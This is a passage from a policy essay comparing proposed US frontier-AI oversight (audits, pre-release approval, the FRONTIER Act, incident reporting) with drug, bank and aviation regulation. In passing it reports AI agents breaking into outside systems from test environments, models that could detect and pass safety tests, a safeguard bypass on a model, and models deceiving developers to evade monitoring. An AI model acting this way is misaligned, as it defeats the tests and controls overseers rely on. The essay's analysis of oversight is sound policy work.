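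|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA drug inspection | Federal and some state staff | Factory and production records, by law | The FDA assigns them; taxes and industry fees pay | Written findings, warning letters, court action |
| White House Accord | Internal and external auditors | Voluntary | No legal rule | None in law |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Four outside organisations | Selected models, code and data; restricted contact with staff | OpenAI chose them | They can report but can't order changes |
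| California panel's advice | Licensed private auditors | Tests throughout a model's life | The state might assign them; developers pay fees | The state could order changes or an emergency shutdown |
| ARI's blueprint | Government examiners, later with accredited verifiers | Models and safety practices, including in-house use | Developer and government choose; fees go through a government fund | Only the government can impose penalties or seek a halt |
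| November 2026 framework | Federal examiners inside companies | Full | The government; no source of money named | Examiners "address" risks; no stated power to stop a release |

Inspection without enforcement has already failed in banking, the industry whose oversight both federal proposals imitate. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its Federal Reserve supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. The supervisors had found many of the bank's problems but had not made it fix them. The November framework could fail in the same way, because it describes in some detail how examiners would get access to companies but says very little about what would happen if a company disagreed with them.

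### Fees, capture and who is independent of whom

The FDA gets much of its money from the companies it regulates. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees when they apply for approval, and in fiscal year 2026 an application with clinical data cost about $4.7 million. Fees now pay for roughly two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs. The FDA uses them to hire staff, and reviews that had often taken more than two years now usually take about one.

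Industry fees could lead to capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. A company pays the fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so the fee on a single application gives the agency no reason to approve it. The more general pressure comes from the renewal of the fees by Congress every five years, because the agency negotiates its review deadlines with the industry beforehand. In 2008 Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data, and the researchers corrected some of it but stood by their main result.

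AI regulators could adopt this kind of funding without the deadlines. ARI proposes that developers pay verifiers through a fund that the regulator runs, much as in the Gujarat experiment. California's panel would add a surcharge to auditors' fees and spend it on CalCompute, a public computing service. That spending is useful, but it would not make the audits more independent.

ARI would also limit the share of a verifier's revenue that can come from any one developer. This safeguard works better in a large market than in a small one. If the rules covered five developers, a verifier that audited all of them for equal fees and had no other business would get 20 per cent of its revenue from each. If the fees were unequal, the largest client would provide more. A cap of 10 per cent would require at least ten clients or substantial other work. ARI accepts that the cap would have to suit the market's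 size, but with so few developers, a government fund and assigned auditors would probably do more than a cap.

People also care about evaluators' independence from groups other than developers. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about catastrophic AI risk. An evaluator that expects disaster might exaggerate a finding, just as one that depends on a client might soften it. Publishing the method and letting others repeat the test would help with both problems.

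Moving government examiners regularly between companies, as ARI proposes, makes them less likely to start thinking like the company staff they work with. Hiring examiners is a harder problem, because the federal testing centre is underfunded and would be a poor base for permanent teams at several companies. Dean Ball thinks private organisations could do much of the checking, and in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* he warns that a single federal licensing body would face political pressure from the industry and its opponents. Representative Josh Gottheimer disagrees, arguing that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

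They could both be right about different tasks. A private auditor can check whether Alder ran the tests in its framework and acted on the results. That rarely requires classified knowledge of how foreign hackers work, but judging whether the tests were hard enough may require it. ARI's split between compliance and adequacy roughly matches this distinction.

### The FRONTIER Act and preemption

If Congress creates a federal system of audits, it also has to decide what happens to state audit systems. A federal statute can override state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. Since December 2025 the Trump administration has tried to discourage state AI laws by executive order, including with a task force to challenge them in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state law.

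In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Twelve days later, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the override.

On 23 July the two sponsors introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act. Section 9(b) would stop states from adding "new substantive obligations" for AI developers on three subjects: disclosure of risks, outside audits and incident reports. It would not affect general laws, rules for people who use or deploy AI, protections for children, or states' own purchasing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But the three barred subjects make up most of the content of state frontier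 laws. Illinois's audit requirement clearly falls within them, although lawyers could argue about whether an existing duty counts as new.

In August another Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, pressed for a committee to take up the bill in September and add language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). In a letter of 16 September, ARI (2026), Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and other groups asked the Senate to require independent audits and set a federal minimum that states could exceed.

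Trahan moved towards this position on 19 November, when she released a summary of a new version with "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the federal one but leave more protective laws in place. The revision would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Trahan may go ahead without him.

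The industry's case for full preemption is that companies need one set of rules. At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, said that states could define AI products differently and that inconsistent rules would hurt small businesses most. Schruers also cited online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the data they could use to do it, according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. His association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions, and that about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI.

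Conflicting rules are a real problem. There are few competent auditors, and if three states each required a slightly different audit of the same company, the auditors would spend much of their time on duplicate work. This is a better argument for a single rule than the burden on small businesses, which hardly applies to this bill. A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP can afford a lawyer in each state that has a frontier law.

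Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, argued the other side at the debate, saying that states can try different approaches and that three years is "a lifetime in AI". His frontier bill failed this year after the White House told Utah's senate leader that it was unfixable. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) notes that the July version of the FRONTIER Act would bar the core of that bill. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center thought Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them, which would also give companies much of the consistency they want.

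Events since SB 53 support Fiefia's point about experiments. California first required developers to publish safety frameworks, Illinois added audits, and California is now considering having auditors assigned to developers. If the June federal draft had become law before Illinois acted, Congress would have had fewer state examples to draw on.

Federal food law lets states run their own meat inspections if they are at least equal to the federal ones, but it doesn't let them require a nutrition label that differs from the FDA's. Requiring states to match federal rules is still popular in Washington. Legal 500's *The FRESH Act Could Upend The Patchwork Of State PFAS Laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state rules on food ingredients and packaging that are "not identical to" the federal rules, even if they are stricter.

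If federal law sets a floor, someone has to decide whether the state or federal law is more protective. Suppose a state requires an audit every year by an auditor that the developer picks, and federal law requires one every two years by an auditor that the government assigns. The state audit is more frequent and the federal one more independent, so neither is plainly more protective. A court could compare the laws as a whole or clause by clause, and if it went clause by clause, the developer might have to meet both requirements. ARI's version would settle some of these cases by treating compliance with the federal duty as compliance with the state one when the federal duty covers the same conduct and is at least as protective.

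The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December, and it will lapse when the new Congress meets in January unless a sponsor reintroduces it. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives.

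## Government approval before release

While auditors usually examine a company that is already free to sell its product, drug law keeps the product off the market until a regulator has seen the evidence and agreed to its sale. Carpenter and Ezell call this approval regulation and define it by the regulator's powers to make a company test its product before taking a further step, such as selling it, and to decide from the results whether the company may take that step.

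Governments often use the power to refuse approval separately from the power to demand test results. A city that limits the number of taxis can refuse a licence, but it doesn't require applicants to test anything. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers of the largest models to report some test results to the government, but it gave officials no power to block a model based on those results.

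A regulator with both powers gives companies a reason to test more. It usually requires stronger evidence than a company would want for itself, so the company has to run extra trials in the way the regulator specifies. Carpenter and Ezell note that most of the cost of approval comes from these trials and very little from the agency's decision.

The veto also affects companies that have no application pending. Drug companies make more money from new products than from old ones, so a company that hides a bad result risks slow and suspicious reviews of everything it develops later. Slow reviews would hurt AI developers at least as much. Dean Ball writes in *What Should Be Done*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that they earn back a significant share of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up.

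### When to approve and when to keep testing

A regulator that wants to do the most good should approve a product if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm:

B > p × H

In deciding whether to approve a model, the regulator weighs the benefit of release against the probability of a catastrophe and the harm it would do. The regulator can also postpone the decision and order another test, which makes sense as long as the information is worth more than what is lost by waiting.

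Suppose Alder, the invented developer, applies to release a model called Alder-3. The release would be worth $30 billion to the public, but experts estimate a 2 per cent chance that it would cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $20 billion, so approving the model at once has a net value of $10 billion. The regulator should refuse if the probability is above 3 per cent, because the expected harm would then exceed the benefit.

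Now suppose the regulator can order a one-month test that nine out of ten dangerous models fail, but so does one in ten safe models. The chance that Alder-3 passes is:

0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98 × 0.9 = 0.884

This includes a 0.002 chance that the model is dangerous and passes anyway. If the regulator approves Alder-3 only when it passes, the expected value is:

0.884 × $30 billion − 0.002 × $1 trillion ≈ $24.5 billion

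Testing Alder-3 is worth $14.5 billion more than approving it immediately, so the regulator should order the test unless a month's delay costs more than that. If the model fails the test, the chance that it is dangerous rises to 15.5 per cent, and the regulator should refuse approval.

A second test of the same accuracy would be a waste of time because it would not change the regulator's decision, even if its errors were independent of the first test's. After one pass, the chance that Alder-3 is dangerous is about 0.2 per cent. If the model then failed the second test, the two results would cancel out and the chance would return to 2 per cent, which is still low enough to approve.

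Alder would do the calculation differently. Suppose it expects a profit of $10 billion and can lose at most $50 billion, everything it owns. Releasing the model then pays unless the probability of a catastrophe exceeds 20 per cent. Even a failed test would raise that probability only to 15.5 per cent, so Alder would release the model whatever the result and has no financial reason to run the test. Its staff might care about more than money, but they would also know that a rival could launch first.

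### When nobody knows the probability

The 2 per cent figure is invented, and nobody can reliably estimate the real one. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described a kind of uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them. Carpenter and Ezell think AI may involve a worse kind, because there may be possible harms that nobody has thought of yet.

If the experts can say only that the probability is between 0.1 and 10 per cent, the expected harm of releasing Alder-3 is between $1 billion and $100 billion, a range that includes the $30 billion benefit. A good test would still often settle whether to approve it. Even a regulator who started at 10 per cent would lower that estimate to 1.2 per cent if the model passed, and could approve the release.

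Not knowing how good the test is is much more damaging. If a dangerous model can detect the test and pass it as often as a safe one, a pass provides no evidence of safety, and a regulator who started at 10 per cent is still at 10 per cent. The size of the harm is also uncertain. If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, the regulator could approve the model only if the probability were below 0.03 per cent, and one pass wouldn't lower a starting estimate of 2 per cent that far.

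A regulator can work out the break-even probability, 3 per cent in Alder's case, and ask experts whether the evidence makes a higher figure plausible. The experts may still disagree, but they will be arguing about the same number. This is more useful than refusing any model for which someone can describe a sufficiently terrible outcome, which would rule out nearly every powerful technology. Carpenter and Ezell reject such a rule as naive and add that an assessment of the worst case should include how people would respond to it.

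The regulator could also approve a small release first. If Alder offered the model to a hundred vetted companies, the public would lose most of the benefit for a while, but fewer people could misuse the model and the regulator would learn from real use.

### Whether frontier AI meets the conditions

Approval regulation has worked for drugs under conditions that took decades to develop. In 2024, Carpenter and Ezell listed six of these conditions and concluded that frontier AI might not yet meet them, though it could later.

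The regulator needs to be able to identify the product it is approving. A developer can identify a model's parameters as exactly as a drug company can identify a molecule, but customers may then modify the model. Requiring a new approval for every change would make it hard for developers to fix bugs, while requiring none would let a company get a weak model approved and then make it more capable. A law can cover new base models fairly easily, but it would need a sensible test for which later changes require a new approval.

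The companies should also be easy to identify. In the United States they mostly are, since the leading developers are few and well known. The businesses that build on their models are harder to identify, and often lack the information or staff to test what they sell. Small companies that distil last year's best models would also be harder to track.

Measurable risk is the condition for approval before release that frontier AI meets least well. Testers can measure a model's hacking ability fairly well, but they have much less evidence for estimating whether it would help a novice make a biological weapon. They have no established warning signs for a model escaping its developer's control. Carpenter and Ezell call the difficulty of measuring risk perhaps the most important obstacle, and better tests since 2024 have not removed it.

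A regulator must also be able to verify that testing took place, which is much harder with AI tests than with drug trials. A compulsory register of tests would help, but someone would have to check it. Carpenter and Ezell count more than 60,000 bank examiners in American government agencies, whereas the federal centre that tests AI models has a budget of $10 million.

A regulator must also be able to see development. The cost of frontier AI helps, because a large training run needs a data centre full of specialised chips, and the company that rents them out can see roughly how much computing its customer is using. American officials would find it much harder to watch a run in another country. Even in the United States, they can learn little from chip use about what a developer's staff do with the finished model.

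The last condition is an industry structure that makes the others possible. Frontier AI has the small number of large companies that Carpenter and Ezell think may be necessary, but it has no equivalent of the doctors, pharmacists and insurers who keep most unapproved medicines away from patients. Anyone can download a foreign model with published parameters without a professional's approval. An American veto would therefore depend partly on other governments adopting something similar. That could happen, since European drug regulation was once looser than American regulation and moved towards it.

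### Harm before release

Approval before sale works for drugs partly because a drug that hasn't reached the market can't do much damage, and few people would want to steal it. An AI model can do harm before release, while its developer is testing it or using it to write code, and a thief could copy it and run it elsewhere.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July during an internal test of an unreleased model. Anthropic has reported four cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems from test environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Meta has also disclosed a testing incident. A regulator that only reviewed models before release would have acted too late in the Hugging Face case. Legislation can easily miss incidents during testing too. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill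 Switch Bill* (2026) reports that a House bill introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach covers only systems offered to others, and only incidents outside structured testing.

Drug regulation once had a similar gap. While Frances Kelsey was refusing to approve thalidomide, its American licensee gave the drug to more than 1,000 doctors for what it called clinical trials, and nearly 20,000 patients took it. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for approving AI models, puts the number of abnormal births in the United States at 17. The 1962 amendments and the rules that followed tightened control of the trials. The equivalent for AI would require developers to get permission before starting a large training run or using a new model inside the company.

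### Approval in stages

*Certified Safe* proposes an approval process based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. A model enters the process before training begins if its developer plans to train it with more than some large amount of compute.

The developer first applies for a Training Authorization, describing the model and the timetable and estimating how the model's abilities will grow during training. The regulator checks that the agreed safety and security measures are in place. While monitoring the training, the regulator writes a Certification Basis, a list of the requirements the model must meet. The developer plans an experiment for each requirement, runs the experiments after training, and the regulator verifies the results. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a deployment card stating the conditions of legal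 use, along with instructions for keeping the model safe afterwards.

Suppose Alder predicts that its next model will complete 100 of 400 virology tasks halfway through training, and it completes 190. The gap shows that Alder doesn't understand how quickly the model is improving. That would give the regulator good grounds to pause the run, even though neither number proves that the model is dangerous. If Alder needed approval only at release, people outside the company might not learn of the gap for months.

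The scheme addresses several of the problems Carpenter and Ezell raise. The planned training run gives the regulator something definite to approve, the applicant identifies itself, and the regulator sees the development and the tests as they happen. The scheme also puts security in place before there is a model to steal. But a developer could still use a model internally without permission, which *Certified Safe* lists among its five main challenges. The paper also treats the compute threshold as a possible weak point.

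Government approval does not solve the problem of how to measure safety. Someone still has to write requirements that would make a model safe enough and design experiments that show whether the model meets them. *Certified Safe* counts these as two more of its challenges and urges researchers and officials to start work on them early. Without good requirements, the regulator's decisions would be arbitrary even if its process were orderly.

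Aviation is an encouraging model, though not quite as encouraging as *Certified Safe* suggests. Its figure of only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010 predates the January 2025 collision near Washington, which killed 67 people, and excludes accidents abroad. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX after delegating much of the work to Boeing's own employees, and two of the planes then crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. Aircraft certification also rests on a century of knowledge about why planes crash.

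### What approval has done for drugs

Thalidomide is the strongest case for requiring approval before release. The FDA's refusal to approve the drug spared the United States most of a disaster that harmed thousands of children elsewhere. But patients can also die because a good drug arrives late or because no company thinks it worth developing, and these deaths don't cause scandals.

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure this harm. Companies had introduced about 41 new drugs a year in the United States between 1951 and 1962, but only 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. He attributed the fall to the 1962 amendments, which required companies to prove that their drugs worked. He concluded from sales data that few of the earlier drugs had been useless, since doctors would have stopped prescribing a drug once they learned that it didn't work. By his estimate, the law hurt patients about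 as much as a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on their medicines.

McGuire, Nelson and Spavins questioned in 1975 whether sales could be used to measure what patients had lost by taking ineffective drugs. Congress had passed a law requiring trials partly because doctors couldn't easily tell which drugs worked. A review of drugs approved before the law supports this criticism. By 1984, the review had covered 3,443 products, and the FDA had judged 1,051 of them ineffective.

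The fall in new drugs also had other causes. In 1978 Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which had looser rules. During the 1960s the research cost of each new drug rose about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. On these figures American regulation may have roughly doubled the cost, which is a serious burden but much less than the whole increase. Peltzman was right that requiring approval does a lot of hidden harm, but he probably underestimated its benefit.

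Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat calculated how strict the FDA should be to minimise total harm for each of 25 of the deadliest diseases. Under the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing a trial. A stricter standard keeps out more useless drugs but also rejects more good ones. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and has few good treatments, they found that the best standard would raise that chance to around 25 per cent, so by this measure the FDA is far too strict. For prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly, the best standard would lower it to between 1 and 2 per cent, which makes the FDA slightly too lax.

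An AI regulator couldn't adjust its standard in the same way, because cancer researchers and hackers can use the same model, but it could vary the terms of access. A vetted hospital might get access to a model's full biological abilities, while the public got a version that refuses dangerous requests.

The FDA also approves many drugs based on a surrogate endpoint, an early sign such as a shrinking tumour that stands in for what patients care about, such as living longer. Researchers still argue about how well this works. Every AI safety test relies on a similar stand-in, because testers can't wait to see whether a model causes a catastrophe. Drug researchers can at least check later whether patients with smaller tumours lived longer.

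### The voluntary review and the Fable 5 order

Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary review in June 2026, gives the government neither of the powers that make up approval regulation. According to the Federal Register text, the government gets 30 days of access before a developer shares the model with "other trusted partners", which may be some time before public release. The developer and the government choose those partners together. A model qualifies for the review based on a classified test of its hacking ability, and a developer can ask whether a model still in development would qualify.

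The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the review could miss dangerous models if major developers refused to take part, if officials defined the covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days was too short. It also noted that federal computers holding sensitive details about many companies' models would be an attractive target.

Later in June the government showed that it could stop a model anyway. Anthropic had just launched Claude Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Amazon researchers got past one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says they did this simply by asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The model identified vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit them. TechCentral reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then placed both models under export controls.

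The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even if they lived in the United States. Anthropic said it couldn't enforce this and shut off both models worldwide. It disputed the danger, showing that weaker models from rivals could do the same thing. Access returned about two weeks later, after a negotiation that Anthropic said had no rules or protocol. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Fable 5 came back with tighter safeguards and passed requests to weaker models more often.

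The launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was then delayed. Ball wrote that it appeared to be available only to a small set of American companies, at the government's request. The order on Fable 5 applied to a model already on sale, so it was closer to a recall than to a refused application. But it gave other developers good reason to ask permission, whatever the executive order said about licences.

### An approval system without a standard

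When Trump signed the order, Ball argued that it would create compulsory licensing in practice, and he later took both cases as confirmation. His main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a licence. He thought officials without a standard would keep saying no. Few of them had any experience of frontier AI, and the staff of the federal testing centre were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the period.

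Ball notes that his essay does not represent OpenAI's views, though OpenAI had an interest in the matter. But he didn't dismiss the government's concerns. He had warned about catastrophic risks while working at the White House, and he blamed officials and their allies who had spent the previous year playing down those risks.

Ball was particularly worried about delay. If a model earns most of its money in six months, a month's wait could cost its developer about a sixth of that. The loss would be smaller if every developer had to wait equally long, because competing models would also arrive later, but foreign rivals wouldn't have to wait. He also argued that developers improve their safeguards by watching how large numbers of people use a model, which they can't do while only a few companies have access. This is a good argument for expanding access gradually, but it is weaker for dangers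 such as biological weapons, where the first failure might be catastrophic.

Officials let Fable 5 return within weeks, so his prediction that they would always refuse was too pessimistic. But they did so after private talks, and the public still didn't know what had made the model acceptable.

Cato opposes an FDA for AI, which it thinks would invite political interference and serve the industry it regulated. But it judged the White House's informal system worse in some ways. Under a law passed by Congress, a regulator would have to publish its reasons, stay within defined powers and allow appeals. Cato said the government had justified the Fable 5 order with verbal evidence and no expert report, even though Anthropic said officials had tested the model and assured the company it was safe. Cato also feared that officials could punish companies they disliked, a particular danger with a product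 that produces speech.

The government may have had unpublished evidence that justified the order, but this criticism shows why approval regulation combines the veto with required tests. Without those tests, a refused developer can't tell what to fix, and other developers can't learn from the refusal.

### A standards body or an agency

In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published an alternative proposal for a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (Finra), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. AI developers would fund the body, but independent technical experts would hold most of its board seats. It would test models for deception and for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology.

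The Indian Express reports that the body would also update its tests regularly, with help from outside experts. Developers would submit models voluntarily at first, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models could be required to pass them before release in the United States. The rules would cover foreign and open models but exempt start-ups and academic systems. The heads of Microsoft and OpenAI welcomed the proposal, and Elon Musk called it a good starting point.

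A published set of tests would have given Anthropic a much better idea of what to expect in June. But the body couldn't take away the government's power to impose export controls, so a determined administration could ignore a passing result. TechCentral also notes that Hassabis did not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the Federal Communications Commission, objected that similar international bodies had worked because members who broke the rules faced real penalties.

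The example of Finra supports Wheeler's point, because American brokers who deal with the public generally have to join it by law, and it can expel them. Hassabis's voluntary phase would lack this power, although it might be a sensible way to try out the tests first. Finra spends most of its effort on the conduct of firms and brokers, so it has less experience of approving individual products than the FDA or the FAA.

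Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that models should be tested, but in a June essay he called for a federal agency modelled on the FAA to do it, with legal power to block unsafe models. The draft bill that his company later shared with Congress is much more limited. According to Baker Botts, it would let only the Commerce Department seek to block a model, and the department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. It would need to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

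Under the FAA's rules, a manufacturer can't sell a new type of airliner for passenger service until it has shown that the design meets the standard. Anthropic's draft would let a developer release a model unless the government could prove it was dangerous. Because these risks are so hard to measure, whichever side has the burden of proof will often lose. The draft would protect developers from another order like the one against Fable 5, but it would rarely stop a model whose danger was likely but unproven.

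### The bills before Congress

The White House has kept to voluntary measures. Sriram Krishnan, its senior AI adviser until the end of June, told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI", even though Kevin Hassett had promised something very similar in May. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December, the companies that signed September's White House accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December and to set minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

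Members of Congress have moved closer to the drug model. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted federal power to block unsafe models, a legal duty of care for developers and an override of state laws. In October, Representative Pramila Jayapal proposed federal charters for AI companies, similar to those for national banks, and approval of high-risk systems before release. *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) notes that her framework is not yet a bill and doesn't define an AI company.

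On 10 November Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act, which would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before its first release and after substantial changes. The NSA would have 30 days to review the model, extendable by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but MeriTalk reports that the developer could release the model if the government missed the deadline.

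The 1938 drug law had a similar deadline of 60 days, after which a drug was approved automatically. In 1962, Congress ended automatic approval and allowed 180 days for review. A deadline addresses Ball's concern about endless delay for developers. But if approval is automatic, an understaffed agency might approve models only because it didn't finish reviewing them in time.

Two stronger proposals appeared in the week of 4 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with the revised FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system, in which developers would need approval to release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democratic representatives and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. All three would give the government some power to block dangerous models.

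| Proposal | Who would examine the model | What could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | Nothing in the order |
| Hassabis's standards body | Its own testers, paid for by the industry | Nothing at first; later, failing the tests |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Registered outside evaluators | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
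| American AI Security Act | The NSA | Ignoring the NSA's recommendations, unless its review is late |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verifiers | A government block on a dangerous model; no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Lack of federal approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators | Failure to meet federal standards, or a decision by the commerce secretary |

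The MONITOR Act comes closest to drug approval at the point of release. The SAFE AI Act deals better with harm before release, because evaluators would test a model before the developer used it internally. It would also let the federal testing centre require developers to limit how quickly their models' abilities grow and to keep humans involved in developing new ones. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills but think it would take effect too slowly. The commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models, but most other measures would wait 18 months. The delay would at least give officials some time to write the missing standard.

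## Incident reports, recalls and withdrawal of models

After the FDA approves a drug, it keeps watching for harm that the trials were too small to reveal. Companies must report any harm they learn of, and sometimes they have to withdraw the product. State AI laws now include a narrower duty to report, but American law has no settled procedure for withdrawing a dangerous model.

### Who has to report harm

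A drug company must tell the FDA within 15 days of learning of a serious side effect that isn't on the drug's label. Serious effects include deaths, hospital stays, lasting disability and birth defects. The 15 days start once the company can identify a patient, a person reporting the event, a suspected drug and the event itself. The company must report even if it doesn't believe the drug was the cause, and under the FDA's rules a report isn't an admission that it was. The company reports milder or already known effects in summaries, every three months for the first three years after approval and then once a year.

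Doctors and patients can also report side effects through a programme called MedWatch, but they don't have to. The FDA gets roughly two million reports a year, most of them through companies.

Since 2009, food factories have had only 24 hours to notify the FDA's Reportable Food Registry when there is a reasonable probability that a food will cause serious illness or death, even if nobody is ill yet. The FDA can also make the company warn its supplier and its customers. A company that catches its own mistake before shipping the food, and fixes or destroys the batch, doesn't have to report it.

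In early 2010 a customer of Basic Food Flavors, a Nevada company, found salmonella in a flavouring called hydrolysed vegetable protein and reported it to the registry. Companies recalled at least 177 products that contained the flavouring, and the FDA knew of no illnesses. If the law had required reports only after someone fell ill, the products would probably have stayed on the shelves longer.

### How analysts find a signal

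One report of a heart attack in someone taking a new drug is weak evidence that the drug caused it, since people also have heart attacks without taking the drug. Analysts therefore check whether heart attacks make up an unusually large share of the reports about that drug. The figures in this table are invented.

| | Heart attack reports | Other reports | Total | Heart attacks as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
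| New drug | 40 | 960 | 1,000 | 4% |
| All other drugs | 5,000 | 495,000 | 500,000 | 1% |

The proportional reporting ratio is one share divided by the other:

(40 / 1,000) ÷ (5,000 / 500,000) = 4

A widely used rule of thumb from 2001 treats a ratio of 2 or more as a signal if there are at least three reports and chance is an unlikely explanation. A signal is a reason to investigate, but the ratio can mislead. If a news story prompted 3,000 more patients to report that the new drug upset their stomachs, heart attacks would make up 40 out of 4,000 reports, or 1 per cent. The ratio would fall to 1 and the signal would disappear, even though just as many people had heart attacks.

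Most side effects also go unreported. In 2006 Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies and found that, in the median study, 94 per cent of reactions never reached a reporting system. If that were true of the new drug, its 40 reports would stand for about 670 heart attacks. The reports don't show how many people took the drug, so they can't show whether that number is alarming. Among 10,000 patients it would be about one in 15, and among five million about one in 7,500, which might be lower than the rate without the drug.

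A developer that hosts its AI model on computers it controls can count users and requests, search whatever conversations it has kept, and rerun a troubling request to see how often the model gives the same answer. Regulators would benefit only if the law required developers to report these numbers. On the California form described by Counsel Stack, developers report the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model, but not how many times people had used the model without trouble.

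### Vioxx

Rofecoxib, sold by the drug company Merck as Vioxx, is a famous case of harm that emerged after approval. The FDA approved it in May 1999 as a painkiller that was easier on the stomach than older arthritis drugs. In 2000 a trial with about 8,000 patients compared it with naproxen, one of those older drugs. Twenty patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, against four on naproxen, although the published article left out three of the 20. Merck suggested that naproxen had protected patients' hearts. The trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether Vioxx had caused heart attacks or naproxen had prevented them.

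The FDA's advisers discussed the results in February 2001, but the agency had to negotiate the label with Merck, and the new warning didn't appear until April 2002. In September 2004 a trial with a placebo group found that Vioxx roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide within days. About 20 million Americans had taken it by then. Graham and colleagues later estimated from a large health insurer's records that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

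Voluntary reports did little to expose the problem. Older people with arthritis often have heart attacks, so few doctors would have suspected a painkiller of causing one. The convincing evidence came from trials and insurance records, which had a comparison group. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA power to require new studies and label changes after approval. An AI regulator would need a similar power to order tests, because it will often have questions about an incident that it can't answer from the report alone.

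### What AI laws count as an incident

New York and California use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", which Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* reproduces. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning an event in which a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model count only if someone is killed or injured. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

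Under this definition, a developer wouldn't have to tell either state that a foreign government had stolen a frontier model's weights unless somebody got hurt. Drug law also mostly requires reports only after a patient has been harmed, but the food registry requires them even if nobody has been. A stolen model is more like contaminated food that has shipped but hasn't yet made anyone ill.

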